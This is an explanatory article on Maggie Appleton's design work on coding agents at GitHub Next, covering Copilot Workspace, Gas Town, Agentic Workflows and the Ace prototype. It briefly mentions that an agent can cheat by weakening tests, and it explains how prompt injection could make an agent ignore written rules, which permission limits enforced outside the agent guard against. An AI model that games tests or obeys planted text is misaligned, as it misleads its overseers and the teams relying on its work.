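# Maggie Appleton's work on AI coding agents at GitHub Next

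## Appleton's role at GitHub Next and the earlier Copilot Workspace

Maggie Appleton is a designer and staff research engineer at GitHub Next, GitHub's research and prototyping team. She works on coding agents, which are programs built on language models that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a task. Agents can produce code faster than people can read it, so somebody has to decide where people should still check the work and what they should be able to change. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, she challenges a common assumption by arguing that helping teams decide what is worth building matters more than producing more code. Two prototypes apply this view: Ace, a workspace that teammates share with an agent, and Chopin, an environment for planning together.

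Appleton studied cultural anthropology at Whitman College. She writes in *About* that the subject was "not terribly employable" and that she switched to freelance design and illustration. She spent 2016 to 2021 at egghead, which makes courses for developers, and then led design at the software company HASH. From June 2022 to June 2024 she was founding product designer at Elicit, a research tool that uses language models to speed up systematic reviews of scientific papers. She then built early AI prototypes for larger technology companies at Normally, a London design studio that closed in January 2025. In a March 2025 entry in her running log, *Now* (Appleton, 2026), she described Lodestone, her own project exploring whether language models could get people to think more instead of less. She joined GitHub Next in October 2025.

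GitHub Next works outside GitHub's regular product groups. Rahul Pandita, one of its researchers, described it in a conference talk, *GitHub Next Explorations* (Pandita, 2024), as about 20 researchers, senior developers and tool builders who reported directly to GitHub's chief executive. The team first tests a prototype by using it heavily, then has the rest of GitHub's staff use it. If the prototype passes both tests, the team releases it as a technical preview, an unfinished version for early adopters outside the company. Some previews become products, as happened with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The team can shelve a project at any stage, and often does. In slides for an October 2024 talk, Eddie Aftandilian of GitHub Next put a gravestone on either side of the name of one shelved project, SpecLang.

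### One change, from issue to pull request

Developers keep a project's files, along with the history of every change to them, in a repository. GitHub Next, for example, has a repository for Monaspace, a family of typefaces for programmers. The Monaspace website has a playground where visitors can see how code in various programming languages looks in the typefaces. The playground has no Rust example, so someone writes an issue, a note attached to the repository, asking for one.

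A developer gives the issue to a coding agent. The agent searches the repository for the relevant files, writes the sample and changes whatever else the sample depends on. The developer then reads a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds to and removes from the code. If the diff looks right, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others review before anyone merges it into the main version of the project.

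A checkpoint is any point where a person can inspect, correct or stop what the agent is building. This example has two, the diff and the pull request, and both come after the agent has made its choices. If the agent misread the issue, the developer finds out by reading finished code. Some agents offer an earlier checkpoint called plan mode, in which the agent describes its planned changes and waits for approval before making them. Steering means changing an agent's direction before or during its work, rather than accepting or rejecting the result.

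GitHub Next built Copilot Workspace around early checkpoints before Appleton joined the team, so it is not her own work. GitHub (2024) announced the tool as a technical preview on 29 April 2024, while Appleton was still at Elicit, after showing an early version at its Universe conference the previous November. GitHub (2024) opened the preview to every paying Copilot customer on 30 December 2024. The preview ended on 30 May 2025, about four months before Appleton took up her post.

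### Who built it, and the idea they started from

GitHub Next presents Copilot Workspace as the work of the whole team. Jonathan Carter headed the team at the launch, according to VentureBeat. Don Syme, the designer of the F# programming language, called himself "one of the originators" of Copilot Workspace, along with the rest of the team, on an earlier version of his staff page. On the current page, he lists it as a project he worked on before GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project for automating work on repositories.

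There is weaker evidence for a more specific credit, that Syme made the first interface of the prototype that grew into Workspace. Cole Bemis, a research engineer on the team, described the tool's development in a 2024 session with GitHub's Chris Reddington, *How GitHub Next took Copilot Workspace from concept to code* (Reddington and Bemis, 2024). The credit to Syme comes from an automatic summary, by the service Recall (2024), of a talk with the same title. It fits his own account, but the summary also gives his name as "Don Sim" and SpecLang as "Speckling", so the detail needs checking against the recording.

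The idea came out of SpecLang, a project that GitHub Next described in *Origins of Copilot Workspace* as a compiler for natural language. A developer would write and maintain a description of the program, and a model would turn it into code that nobody needed to keep. The difficulty was stability, because a language model can produce different code from the same description, and a small change of wording can alter parts of the program that the developer didn't mean to change.

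In 2023 the team reversed the arrangement and tried treating the code as permanent and the description as disposable. They called the result Extract, Edit, Apply. A model extracts a short description from existing code, the user edits the description to show what should change, and the model applies that change to the code. GitHub Next's *Extract, Edit, Apply* gives a second reason for working this way. People who ask for a change in plain language have to "find the words" for it, including words that identify the right piece of a large program, and often they can't. Correcting an existing description is easier than writing one from scratch. The method also works on old, undocumented code.

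### The workflow, and what a user could change

Copilot Workspace stretched those three steps into a longer sequence that began with a task, most often a GitHub issue. Pandita took the Monaspace issue through it on stage in 2024, which makes it possible to follow one change all the way. (To save time he used stored results; he said that generating them live took minutes.)

Workspace began with the task, which it read from the issue's title, text and comments. The user could rewrite that text to add detail or rule something out without changing the original issue. The model then used the task to write a "topic", a single question about the codebase that summarized the request. GitHub Next's *Copilot Workspace User Manual* recommends using the topic as the earliest and quickest check, because there is no point in going on if the question is wrong.

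Copilot Workspace then produced a specification made up of two bulleted lists. The first described how the code currently behaved, and the second described how it should behave once the task was complete. In the Monaspace example, the first list included the lack of Rust support, and the second included adding a syntax-highlighting package, listing it as a dependency, and updating related files. Users could edit, delete or regenerate either list, to correct the model's understanding of the existing program in the first or change the goal in the second. GitHub Next intended the second list to define success and leave implementation details to the plan, but the Monaspace list included some of those details, such as the name of the package.

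To write the specification, the model had to identify the relevant files, using a mix of language-model techniques and ordinary code search. Users could see which files were selected but could influence the selection only indirectly, by naming files in the task description.

The plan listed every file that Workspace would create, change, move, rename or delete, with the steps for each one. The Monaspace plan covered three files. The user could rewrite or add steps, or remove a file from the list. The model wrote code only after the user pressed a button, working one file at a time and showing each as a diff. The user could also edit the diff to make small fixes without prompting the model again.

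According to GitHub Next's *Copilot Workspace*, the tool's project page, a user who disliked the code could edit the specification or the plan, and the tool would regenerate every later step from the new version. For a smaller correction, the user could change the steps for particular files and regenerate only those. In January 2025, GitHub's *Copilot Workspace* (2025) update added a notice for when users needed to update the specification because the task had changed, which suggests that the specification did not always update automatically.

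Before sending the work to colleagues, users could build and run it on a cloud machine. Pandita asked for a command to install and start the site, got an unsuitable one, corrected it by hand, and eventually got the page running with a Rust sample on it. Finally, the user opened an ordinary pull request in their own name. It included a link to a read-only copy of the workspace, so reviewers could see the specification and plan as well as the diff.

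### "Co-agents"

The reason for all these stages is that large changes are hard to check. A suggestion of two or three lines is easy to judge and easy to ignore, but a change across several files takes much longer to read, and the larger it is, the more likely it contains a mistake. GitHub Next argued that correcting the model early helps in two ways. It gives the model information it lacked, which makes the code more likely to be right. It also leaves the user with a clear expectation of what should change and where, so someone who has just approved a plan for three files will notice if the diff changes a fourth.

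In *Origins of Copilot Workspace* the team made this a general principle. An AI that takes steps towards a solution must "take the human with it", letting them review, steer and control every step. Agents meant to assist people therefore have to be "co-agents". The team thought that people talking about "agents" tended to overlook this, and did not claim to have "fully cracked it" in its own design.

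The principle is persuasive, but GitHub Next published little to show how well it worked in practice. The manual's list of evaluation methods includes benchmark tasks, the team's own daily use of the tool, and a round of user studies in January 2024 in which GitHub employees all attempted a standard task, but the team gives no results for any of them. Readers would want to know whether people who edited a specification then caught more mistakes in the code, or caught them sooner.

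### Henley's objection

Austin Henley, an early user who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and had previously worked with the GitHub Next team, thought Copilot Workspace failed at its purpose. He published a critique on the day of the launch, after using the tool for several days. *How I would redesign Copilot Workspace* called it a "heavy" one-and-done code generator that was difficult to iterate with. One-line changes took more than five minutes. In four of his last five attempts, the generated code ignored the specification, even when he had only asked it to add a comment, and he would have used the code from just 2 of 12 attempts. However, he thought the plans were usually good.

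Those numbers come from one person using a tool at the very start of its preview, and Henley expected the models to improve and his feedback to become outdated quickly. His other objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. He argued that Workspace reduced his job to saying what he wanted and reviewing the result, which cut out digging through the code and building a mental model of how it works. He couldn't ask follow-up questions or compare several designs, whereas a good human partner would do both and show progress along the way. He thought people would struggle to review a complex change in one pass even with a perfect model.

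This is a serious problem for the idea of co-agents. Workspace had editable checkpoints at every stage, yet Henley still felt that he was reviewing someone else's work. Users can be allowed to correct a list of bullet points without understanding the program well enough to know which bullet is wrong.

GitHub Next does not seem to have answered him directly, but its later changes to the tool closely match his complaints. In September 2024 it added "brainstorming", which let users ask the tool any question at any point, see alternative solutions where there were several, and attach the ones they liked to the task. The team wrote that the specification panel had helped users create thousands of pull requests, but that it had been clear "for a while" that they could do a lot better. The same month, they made revisions to the plan incremental and marked each new step with a blue dot, so that users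 could easily see what had changed. In October they added suggested fixes for failed builds and tests, and a "follow up" check that looked for other code the change might have broken.

Speed was harder to fix. Workspace rewrote whole files even when only a few lines needed to change, because the team had found this more thorough. The manual lists the resulting delay on large files as a known issue.

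Copilot Workspace began with review at every step, but within a year it had moved towards letting users choose how much to review. From late September 2024, they could generate the plan and the code in a single step. The team argued that users lost no steerability, because anyone who spotted a mistake in the plan could cancel, revise it and start again. That is less true for users who aren't reading the plan while the code appears. In later advice to users, GitHub described the specification and brainstorming stage as optional.

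### After the preview

GitHub Next announced the end of Copilot Workspace in *Copilot Workspace Sunset*, a notice that one of its members posted on 21 May 2025 (idan, 2025). The team described Workspace as its second attempt at repository-wide suggestions. The first, a bot that developers could summon into a pull request, had come too early for the models then available. The team said that Workspace's techniques for reasoning about codebases too large to fit into a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) were now central to newer products from GitHub and Microsoft. It pointed users to two modes of Microsoft's code editor VS Code and to GitHub's new Copilot coding agent, but conceded that these were not "a 1:1 match".

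Many of the users who replied missed being able to control the agent more than they missed the code it wrote. One wrote that Workspace had let developers guide the agent and so make more complex changes. Another had never got decent edits out of it, "but the whole process of planning felt really good". Henley had reached a similar verdict a year earlier. People who comment on a farewell notice mostly liked the product, so these replies are weak evidence about users in general, but they do suggest that some users valued the planning for its own sake.

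*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) surveys several other tools that use the sequence of specification, plan and code. One is GitHub's open-source Spec Kit, in which a person reviews and refines the output of each phase before the next begins. It closely resembles Workspace, though that doesn't establish that one came from the other. Tessl, another tool in the survey, uses the older SpecLang arrangement, in which developers maintain the specification and the tool regenerates the code from it. In *Intent, meet Toolchain* (2025), Syme compares SpecLang, Workspace and newer tools, and asks whether code is losing its long-held primacy over specifications.

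The effort of checking AI output, which Workspace was meant to reduce, has grown along with the agents. When GitHub (2026) widened access to its Copilot desktop app in June 2026, eight months after Appleton joined GitHub Next, it told developers that their work was turning into managing agents' output: reading through chat transcripts, searching for the diff that matters, and repeating themselves to get an agent back on course.

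## When developers can stop reading the code

Copilot Workspace let people make corrections at every stage. Steve Yegge, a programmer who has blogged about the software industry for twenty years, took the opposite approach with Gas Town, a system that runs dozens of coding agents at once. He built it entirely by prompting, and wrote that he had never seen its code and never cared to. Programmers call this way of working vibe coding.

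Appleton's January 2026 essay, *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, took the system seriously without recommending it. She called the system design fiction, meaning an object made as if it came from the near future, to start an argument about that future. Yegge made a stronger claim in *The Future of Coding Agents*, where he wrote that Gas Town did work, "and astonishingly fast", though he admitted that it needed a lot of manual steering. Appleton had only "lightly poked at it", so her account of how it behaves relies on his manifesto and on what other people told her.

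A user of Gas Town talks to one agent, the Mayor, which breaks requests into tasks and assigns them but writes no code. Temporary workers called Polecats each complete one task, submit it and disappear. The Witness supervises them and prompts any that stall. The Refinery merges the finished work into the main version, one change at a time. If two changes conflict badly, the Refinery can redo the work to fit or ask a person. A feature can therefore be written, reworked and merged without anyone reading its code.

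### Design as the bottleneck

Appleton first argues that when dozens of agents write code, a project moves only as fast as people can make design and planning decisions. Agents can't supply a person's "context, taste, preferences, and vision", so somebody still has to decide how a feature should feel, which feature matters most and what to build first. Those decisions may take days when the code takes minutes. Yegge had already noticed that Gas Town got through plans so quickly that he had to do a great deal of design and planning to keep it busy. Appleton found that these decisions also limited the speed of her own work, even with only a handful of agents running.

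Her main example is Gas Town itself. Yegge produced 75,000 lines of code in 17 days and, by his own account, kept adding components until the system could sustain itself. Appleton thinks he never designed it, meaning he didn't work out beforehand which concepts would make it effective and easy to understand. Friends and colleagues who tried it told her it suited Yegge's way of thinking and nobody else's. She sees a wider danger that, because prompting is so easy, developers don't stop to consider what they are building until the bad decisions have piled up.

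One hurried project by one man is weak evidence, and people wrote muddled software in a hurry long before they had agents. Some of the decisions on her list also seem harder to automate than others. Which feature to build first depends on what a company needs and can afford, and a model won't have that information unless someone provides it. How to structure the program is a more technical question, and better models may eventually handle it as well as most developers do.

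The blogger Allen Pike (2026), in *Link*, agreed with Appleton that judging what to build, and whether it has been built well, becomes the core of the work. A commenter called qcnguy, whom she quotes, said the bottleneck is how fast people can review code and agree to take responsibility for it. This is a real alternative to her view, because someone still has to answer for the result even when the plan is good.

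### Distance from the code

Yegge's refusal to look at his code raised the question of whether other developers should still look at theirs. Appleton asks how much distance a developer should keep from the code on a particular job, meaning how much of the reading and editing to leave to agents. She thought people were instead choosing sides as a matter of identity, with purists who check every diff on one side and enthusiasts who direct fleets of agents on the other. She lists six conditions that should determine the distance.

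Two jobs show how the conditions work. In one, an experienced developer builds a new personal blog alone. In the other, a hospital software team of mixed experience changes the part of an old system that calculates drug doses. (Appleton mentions blogs and dosages when she discusses the cost of failure; the other details are for illustration.)

Her first condition is the domain and programming language. It is hard to describe in words how a page should look or an animation should move, so Appleton always ends up adjusting the CSS, the code that controls a page's appearance. Models are also better at popular web tools such as React than at languages such as Rust or Haskell. The blog's owner will probably have to edit the styling by hand. A dose calculation is easier to state exactly, although the hospital's system may use a language that models handle badly.

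Feedback loops matter because agents do better when they can check their own work, by running tests or opening a browser and taking screenshots. The hospital team can write tests with known right answers, such as the correct drug dose for a patient of a given weight. There is no such test for whether the blog looks good. If these were the only conditions, the dosage software would be the better job to leave to agents.

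Whether developers can stop reading the code depends partly on how much harm a failure could do. Broken images on a blog do little harm, but medical software that gives the wrong dose can kill someone. Organisations that make medical software also employ people to sign off on compliance, who need to see and understand the code.

An older codebase also gives developers more reason to read the code. On a new project, an agent can choose the structure, and the developer can throw it out if it's bad. The hospital's system contains years of conventions and code that exists for reasons nobody remembers, and an agent may well add a fourth way of doing something the system already does in three ways.

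Having more collaborators adds to the difficulty. The blog's owner has nobody to consult, but the hospital team has to agree on coding standards, instructions for its agents and a way to review their work. Otherwise, one member's agent may rename parts of the database that other members rely on.

The last condition is experience, which can differ between two people working on the same file. A senior developer may recognise code that will fail under heavy use, while a newer colleague may see the tests pass and not know what else to look for. The newer colleague should therefore read more of the code.

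So the blogger can leave most of the code unread but will still edit the styling, while the hospital team should read every change, even if agents write all the code. Appleton's idea of distance covers both reading code to check it and editing it by hand, though a developer may need to do one without the other. She also gives no rule for weighing one condition against another. The lack of a rule hardly matters for drug doses, where the harm from a failure outweighs every other condition, but it would matter for an internal sales tool with good tests, old code and a junior team.

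### Guardrails

In January 2026 Appleton put herself in the "code-must-be-close camp" for most serious professional work. She ran a few agents at a time, paid close attention to diffs and regularly checked the code in an editor. She expected to shift to working at a distance from the code over the next year or two. She thought better models would help, but that the infrastructure around them mattered far more: tests, quality gates that code must pass before merging, and specialist agents for security, debugging and code quality.

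Yegge expected nearly the reverse. He thought Gas Town would become more stable during 2026 without any work from him, partly because the models would get smarter.

Some readers of the essay doubted that such an elaborate system was necessary. In the Hacker News discussion that pavel_lishin (2026) started, the commenter thorum suspected that the approach assumed slow agents. If one agent could finish a feature in seconds, there would be less reason to run thirty in parallel and supervise them. Planning would then be even more of a bottleneck. Another commenter, mohsen1, had built a similar system and eventually decided to have agents use ordinary issues and pull requests, which already come with automated tests and code review.

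Appleton's own example of guardrails resembles that suggestion. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the project Syme took up after Copilot Workspace, runs agents inside GitHub Actions, which many projects already use for automated tests. Agents start at a set time or in response to an event such as a new issue or pull request. Before reaching the main version, every change could trigger a security review, an accessibility audit and a documentation update, alongside the usual tests. Appleton reports that the team building the tool rarely touches code and mostly directs agents from their phones.

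GitHub put Agentic Workflows into technical preview on 13 February (GitHub, 2026), a few weeks after her essay, and into public preview on 11 June. Idan Gazit, who leads GitHub Next, demonstrated it on his personal website in a conference talk (AI Engineer, *Realtime multiplayer, automation, and you*, 2026). He wanted an agent to check every day for new versions of Astro, the framework his site uses, read the release notes, make the necessary changes and open a pull request. The instructions are in plain English in a text file. A block of settings at the top lets the agent read the repository but not write to it directly, limits it to certain tools and websites, and allows it to open at most one pull request or do nothing.

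These limits are enforced outside the agent's instructions because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and obeys. A compromised agent might ignore a written rule against opening 500 pull requests, but it can't get past a system that accepts only one. The agent also has no access to passwords or keys. If it needs a service that requires one, it asks a separate program to make the call.

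In Gazit's harder example, the agent upgraded the site by two major versions, repaired the affected code, checked that the site still built and listed what was left to do by hand. Gazit looked at a preview of the site and found that it worked. This is an example of a developer working at a distance from the code, on a job where a mistake would do little harm.

The permission settings limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but they can't show that its code is correct. Appleton relies on tests and on agents that review other agents' work to check that. A reviewing agent is also a language model and may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, so developers probably have to rely more on the tests than on the reviews.

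### How her position moved during 2026

By March some companies had gone further than Appleton. The programmer Simon Willison described not reading the code as the newest stage in how developers adopt AI, and gave the example of the security company StrongDM and its "software factory".

In a talk that spring, *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment*, Appleton (2026) called implementation "rapidly becoming a solved problem" and said the new bottleneck was agreement within a team. But she found that people still had to work directly on front-end code because agents were bad at CSS.

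In their September introduction to *Chopin*, her planning prototype at GitHub Next, Appleton and her colleagues wrote that "swathes of senior developers" had put away their text editors and stopped reading diffs closely, and that "we" no longer needed to care about syntax or variable names. This went well beyond her position in January, when she had expected her own move in this direction to take a year or two.

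They give no figures for how many developers had done this, and because they wrote the introduction jointly, it is not quite a statement of her own habits. They also attach conditions: a frontier model, rigorous planning, and plenty of tests and checks. The tests and the seniority of the developers match two of the six conditions in her essay. They leave out the consequences of failure and the age of the codebase, the two conditions that should worry the hospital team most. A frontier model now comes first in the list, although in January she thought models mattered much less than the tools around them.

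She kept her argument about planning after the change, and it became more important to her. If nobody steps in while the agents work, people have to catch bad decisions either beforehand or in review. GitHub Next described both planning and review as unsolved, which partly answers qcnguy's objection, but ranked planning higher because everything else follows from it.

Appleton had not become more trusting of agents in general. In August she wrote in her log that always-on assistants such as OpenClaw might one day take over much of household planning. But she said that giving one access to email, a calendar and a debit card opened "a security hellhole", and she called such assistants a "check back next year" technology. This is compatible with what she wrote about code a month later, because a developer can test a code change and undo it before anyone relies on it, whereas a payment doesn't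 go through a pull request. Such an assistant also needs the kind of access that Agentic Workflows is designed to withhold.

### How well agent-written code holds up

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives good support to Appleton's confidence in tests. The researchers took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on the original developers' code and once on the agents' own earlier work. Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. When the researchers also required the tests from all earlier tasks to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

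The damage came mostly from code that was already broken. In 68% of cases, the agents' earlier work was already failing tests from previous tasks when a new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. The tests were hidden from the agents, so the experiment comes close to showing what happens without the safeguards Appleton wants. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams should run all their earlier tests after every change, and that reviewing agents' code for style or structure does little for later maintenance.

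They also found a case in which tests were not enough. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. It fixed only the lines that the task exercised, whereas the original developer's fix covered the whole file. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next one, then broke when later code relied on the wider fix. Bill de hÓra worried about this sort of failure in *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*. He argued that an ordinary program usually fails with an error in a known place, while an agent can return something plausible but wrong. He was responding to Yegge, but his point also applies to Appleton. In his experience, agents are most useful with a small set of tools and a well-defined task.

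Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents often had more trouble building on code written by agents than on equivalent code written by people, even when the earlier code had passed its tests. The agents solved fewer follow-on tasks on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest drop was 13.1 points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better, and a person reading the diff might notice these changes even if the tests don't catch them.

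The two studies may disagree because the changes they tested differed in size. The typical change that Pan and colleagues used was 17 lines in a single file. Patel and colleagues saw the smallest average drop on bug fixes and the largest on refactoring (reorganising existing code). They also used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which could also explain the disagreement. Neither study's results separate the effect of change size from the effect of the model.

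Code that passes automated tests can still fail human review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human work that their projects had merged. Some objections were about style, which may matter less if only agents will read the code. Others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the rejection rate may well have fallen.

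None of these experiments compares developers who read diffs with developers who don't. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) comes closest, covering 854,139 lines of code merged into real projects across 215 repositories. Code from agents that worked under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, stayed unmodified for longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works autonomously, showed no reliable difference from human code. This is only weak support for staying close to the code, because projects may give the two kinds of agent different work, and a line can survive for years because nobody has had a reason to change it. People, rather than agents, usually made the later changes to the agents' code.

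## Where people check the work: team agreement and the Ace prototype

Appleton's spring talk is about whether anyone wants the changes that coding agents make, which none of the studies of agent-written code examined. She began with a picture of a wall of terminals, all running coding agents on one person's machine. She called the idea behind it the "one man, two dozen Claudes" theory of the future, after Anthropic's models. The theory is that a single developer with enough agents can do the work of a whole team.

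She thinks the theory fails because people make software together. Engineers, designers and product managers have to agree on what they are building and why, and they won't agree any sooner if one of them produces more code. She compared the theory to expecting nine women to make a baby in one month.

Companies would often still need agreement on features even if each developer could do the work of five. They could employ fewer developers, and a smaller team has less to agree on. Yegge built Gas Town without a team. But the people who disagree about a feature are often not developers. A company that halves its engineering staff still has a designer, support staff who hear complaints, and a manager who controls the budget.

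### An obedient agent and an unwanted feature

Appleton calls agreement within a team "alignment". In AI safety, the word usually means that an AI system does what people intend it to do, and a team can have either kind without the other.

The app in her demo is a calm version of Hacker News, the discussion site for programmers. It shows only the top stories from the last three months, so nobody needs to check it every day. Suppose one developer tells an agent to add a notification for every new story. The agent builds what the developer intended and the tests pass, but the rest of the team opens the pull request and finds a feature that defeats the purpose of the app.

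A more obedient agent would have built the same thing, while a more thoughtful one might have asked whether notifications belonged in a calm app, but only because someone had written the app's purpose in the project's description. Even when a team agrees on every detail of a feature, the agent can still cheat by weakening the tests. Appleton's talk and Ace deal with disagreement among people, so a team that uses Ace still needs safeguards against a misbehaving agent.

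### How the early checks disappeared

Teams used to plan, build and review, and building was slow. Appleton points out that this left time for conversations in Slack (a workplace chat program), on video calls, and in comments on issues and draft pull requests. A senior colleague could catch a mistake while the work was half done, and the whole team had seen the code take shape by the time it merged. Much of this checking happened without anyone having to schedule it.

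An agent can now open a pull request a couple of minutes after someone logs the issue. Appleton says that code takes so little effort to produce that people don't stop to think before they prompt, and that many of the early conversations never happen. Plan mode could have replaced some of them, but in most tools the plan stays on one person's computer, where colleagues can't check it and its owner may not read it.

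The pull request then has to replace all the missing checkpoints. Reviewers seeing the change for the first time have to judge whether the code works, whether the approach makes sense and whether the feature should exist. Appleton says pull requests were never designed for this and do it badly. GitHub's business depends on issues and pull requests, but she says very few people inside the company think they are ideal for the future of engineering.

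Appleton told the audience that "we know" review time for generated code has increased, but she gave no figure or source. METR's blind review offers some indirect support, because it suggests that reviewers can't safely approve changes just because they pass the tests. But METR recorded verdicts, and a high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewing takes longer than it used to.

Her argument doesn't depend on the size of the increase, though. Even if review took no longer than before, a team that waits until the pull request to discuss a feature would still be discussing it after the agent had built it.

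### Wasted work and coordination debt

Appleton divides the damage into wasted work and coordination debt. Wasted work means building the wrong thing, such as a feature no one asked for or a finished change that the team throws out because important criticism came too late. Coordination debt is the cleanup needed when people didn't agree first. For example, two agents make conflicting edits to the same files, two engineers' agents both build the same feature, or pull requests pile up that nobody has the context to review.

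She has said she sees these problems at other companies and within GitHub. *The next frontier*, Krzysztof Cieślak's abstract for a talk on Ace, gives nearly the same list. He is her colleague and worked on the prototype, so this isn't independent confirmation.

An unwanted feature can be wasteful even if an agent can build it in ten minutes and the team can delete it in one. Appleton points to the opportunity cost, since a team can't build everything and whatever it picks takes the place of something else. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, a later conference, Gazit pointed to the financial cost. He said a small misunderstanding can grow into a lot of work, and the company pays for the tokens, the units of text that models process.

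Appleton accepts that easily produced code helps in one way, because building a rough version may be the quickest way to find out whether people agree. She wants planning and building to form a cycle in which the team makes something, discusses what is wrong with it and tries again. She doesn't consider an experiment wasteful if everyone expects to throw it away, but she does if its author thought the code was finished.

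Agents could also do some of the cleanup. Gas Town's Refinery already reworks conflicting changes, and an agent that could see two colleagues' tasks might detect that they were the same. Deciding that a feature shouldn't exist is much harder to hand over to an agent.

### What agents can't find in the code

Appleton argues that most of what a team needs for that decision is in people's heads. It includes what the company can afford, who decides, what the leaders want the product to become, what user research has found and what the organisation has built before. An agent can search every file in a repository and learn very little of this. Gazit gave two blunter examples, a vice-president whose favourite colour is purple and a good deal on Microsoft's Azure cloud that settles where the team should build.

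Her claim that agents can "never discover this context on their own" is too strong for much of that context, because companies write down budgets, research findings and past decisions, and an agent with access to those documents could read them. The claim is more convincing about office politics, but people may be least willing to discuss that in a chat the whole team can read. For example, a designer who chooses purple to please the vice-president probably won't say so where the vice-president can see it.

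### Inside an Ace session

Ace, short for Agent Collaboration Environment, is GitHub Next's attempt to bring that context into the work as it happens. Appleton gave its first public demo in the talk. The screen looks like Slack, with a list of sessions on the left. Each session is a chat that teammates share with a coding agent. Each has its own cloud computer, isolated from the others, and its own branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version.

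Appleton opened a session for the Hacker News app, typed two commands to install and start it, and got a live preview beside the chat. She asked the agent to make the theme purple, and the preview changed to match. The agent saved the change with a short description, and she could open the diff. She said people expect all this from any coding agent.

Appleton then asked for more colour themes, and two colleagues, Nate and Idan, posted screenshots and suggested alternatives. Nate told the agent to add a teal theme, although she had started the session. Since they were all using the same cloud computer, any of them could run the app and see the results of the others' commands. Normally a colleague who wants to look at unfinished work has to put their own work aside, download the branch and get it running.

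The agent receives the whole conversation as part of its prompt, so the team can discuss a change and then tell the agent to go ahead. People who join later can read every earlier prompt. This matters to Appleton because colleagues who receive only a finished plan can't tell which ideas came from the person and which from the model. If they can see that a developer asked for a search box but the agent chose the database by itself, they know which choice to question first.

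Leaving the agent to work out what the team decided is risky, because people sometimes stop arguing without agreeing, and any of them can still tell the agent to start. Gazit said models are good at finding the final state of a conversation in which people keep changing their minds. Neither talk included a way to settle who makes the final decision. During his demo, Gazit accidentally sent a remark about colours as a terminal command. It did no harm, but Ace is meant to be usable by designers, product managers and support staff who may never have used a terminal.

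Once the team liked the themes, it opened a pull request from inside Ace, with a link back to the session in the description. Copilot Workspace had similarly linked to its specification and plan. Colleagues who don't use Ace can review the change on GitHub as usual. Ace still uses pull requests, which Appleton criticises, but at least some of the team will have discussed the feature before one is opened.

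### Changing a plan before the agent builds it

For larger features, Appleton has the agent write a plan first. Her example was a feature that would let readers of the Hacker News app choose a time range instead of always seeing the last three months. The agent's plan opened as a shared document, where she could see her teammates' cursors and everyone could edit the text.

The plan used a segmented control, a row of joined buttons with one for each option. Nate suggested a dropdown menu instead, and Idan updated the requirements so the agent would build one. When everyone was happy with the details, Appleton went back to the chat and told the agent to go ahead. She then moved on to another part of Ace and never showed the audience the finished control.

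Without the shared plan, Nate would have first seen the row of buttons in a pull request. He could have asked for a change then, but he might have let it go because the buttons worked and someone had already finished the job. Asking him earlier reduces that risk. But the example is a very easy one, since an agent could replace the buttons with a menu in minutes even after they were built. A decision about how to store users' data would have been a better test, because the rest of the program soon depends on it.

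Gazit repeated the exercise at the AI Engineer World's Fair. He and a colleague, Russ, edited a plan for the same feature, discussing an "all time" option and removing "today". Gazit told the agent to build it and continued his talk without showing a result. He also hadn't waited for an earlier colour change, because the Wi-Fi was slow. An agent can almost certainly build a dropdown menu, so it would be more useful to know whether teams that plan this way discard less work, which a stage demo can't establish.

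When an interviewer asked Appleton whether agents do better work with all this shared context, she said she didn't know that the quality was necessarily higher. She thought agents could already do nearly anything, and that the important thing was what people asked them to build. Her case for Ace therefore rests on teams making better choices about what to build, which is harder to measure than whether code passes its tests.

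When three people edit a plan together, they are also holding a kind of meeting. Appleton wants people to share what they know "without adding process and overhead", but if agents let a team attempt five features a day, someone has to read five plans a day. Her answer is for teams to build fewer things and spend the time they save on research, design and argument. Ace can make those discussions easier to start, but people still have to make time for them.

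It is less clear how much time agents have saved. Appleton says implementation used to take so much effort that teams had little left for anything else. Gazit cited a study in which about 100 developers spent only 5% of their time typing. Both can be true if implementation also includes finding the right code and working out how it behaves. Agents can do much of that too, but then developers lose some of the understanding Henley worried about and bring less of it to the plan.

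### Keeping up with colleagues, and being watched

Ace's dashboard is for people who can't keep track of what everyone else is doing. On a Monday morning it showed Appleton work she had left unfinished on Friday and let her reopen the session with one click. A panel called Team Pulse summarised her colleagues' recent work. Nate had been building a "lobby" channel, and David had been fixing problems with access tokens. A developer who sees that a colleague is already changing the files they need can talk to that colleague first and avoid conflicting changes.

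She would like agents to bring in relevant colleagues as well as summarise. If a developer is about to rework a component that a colleague built six months ago, the agent could bring that colleague into the session. She says she doesn't know how to do this without it feeling invasive. She imagined a bot that pings people five times every morning to suggest who they should talk to, and her interviewer said people would block it out. The dashboard avoids this problem because people open it when they choose, but it can't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to look for.

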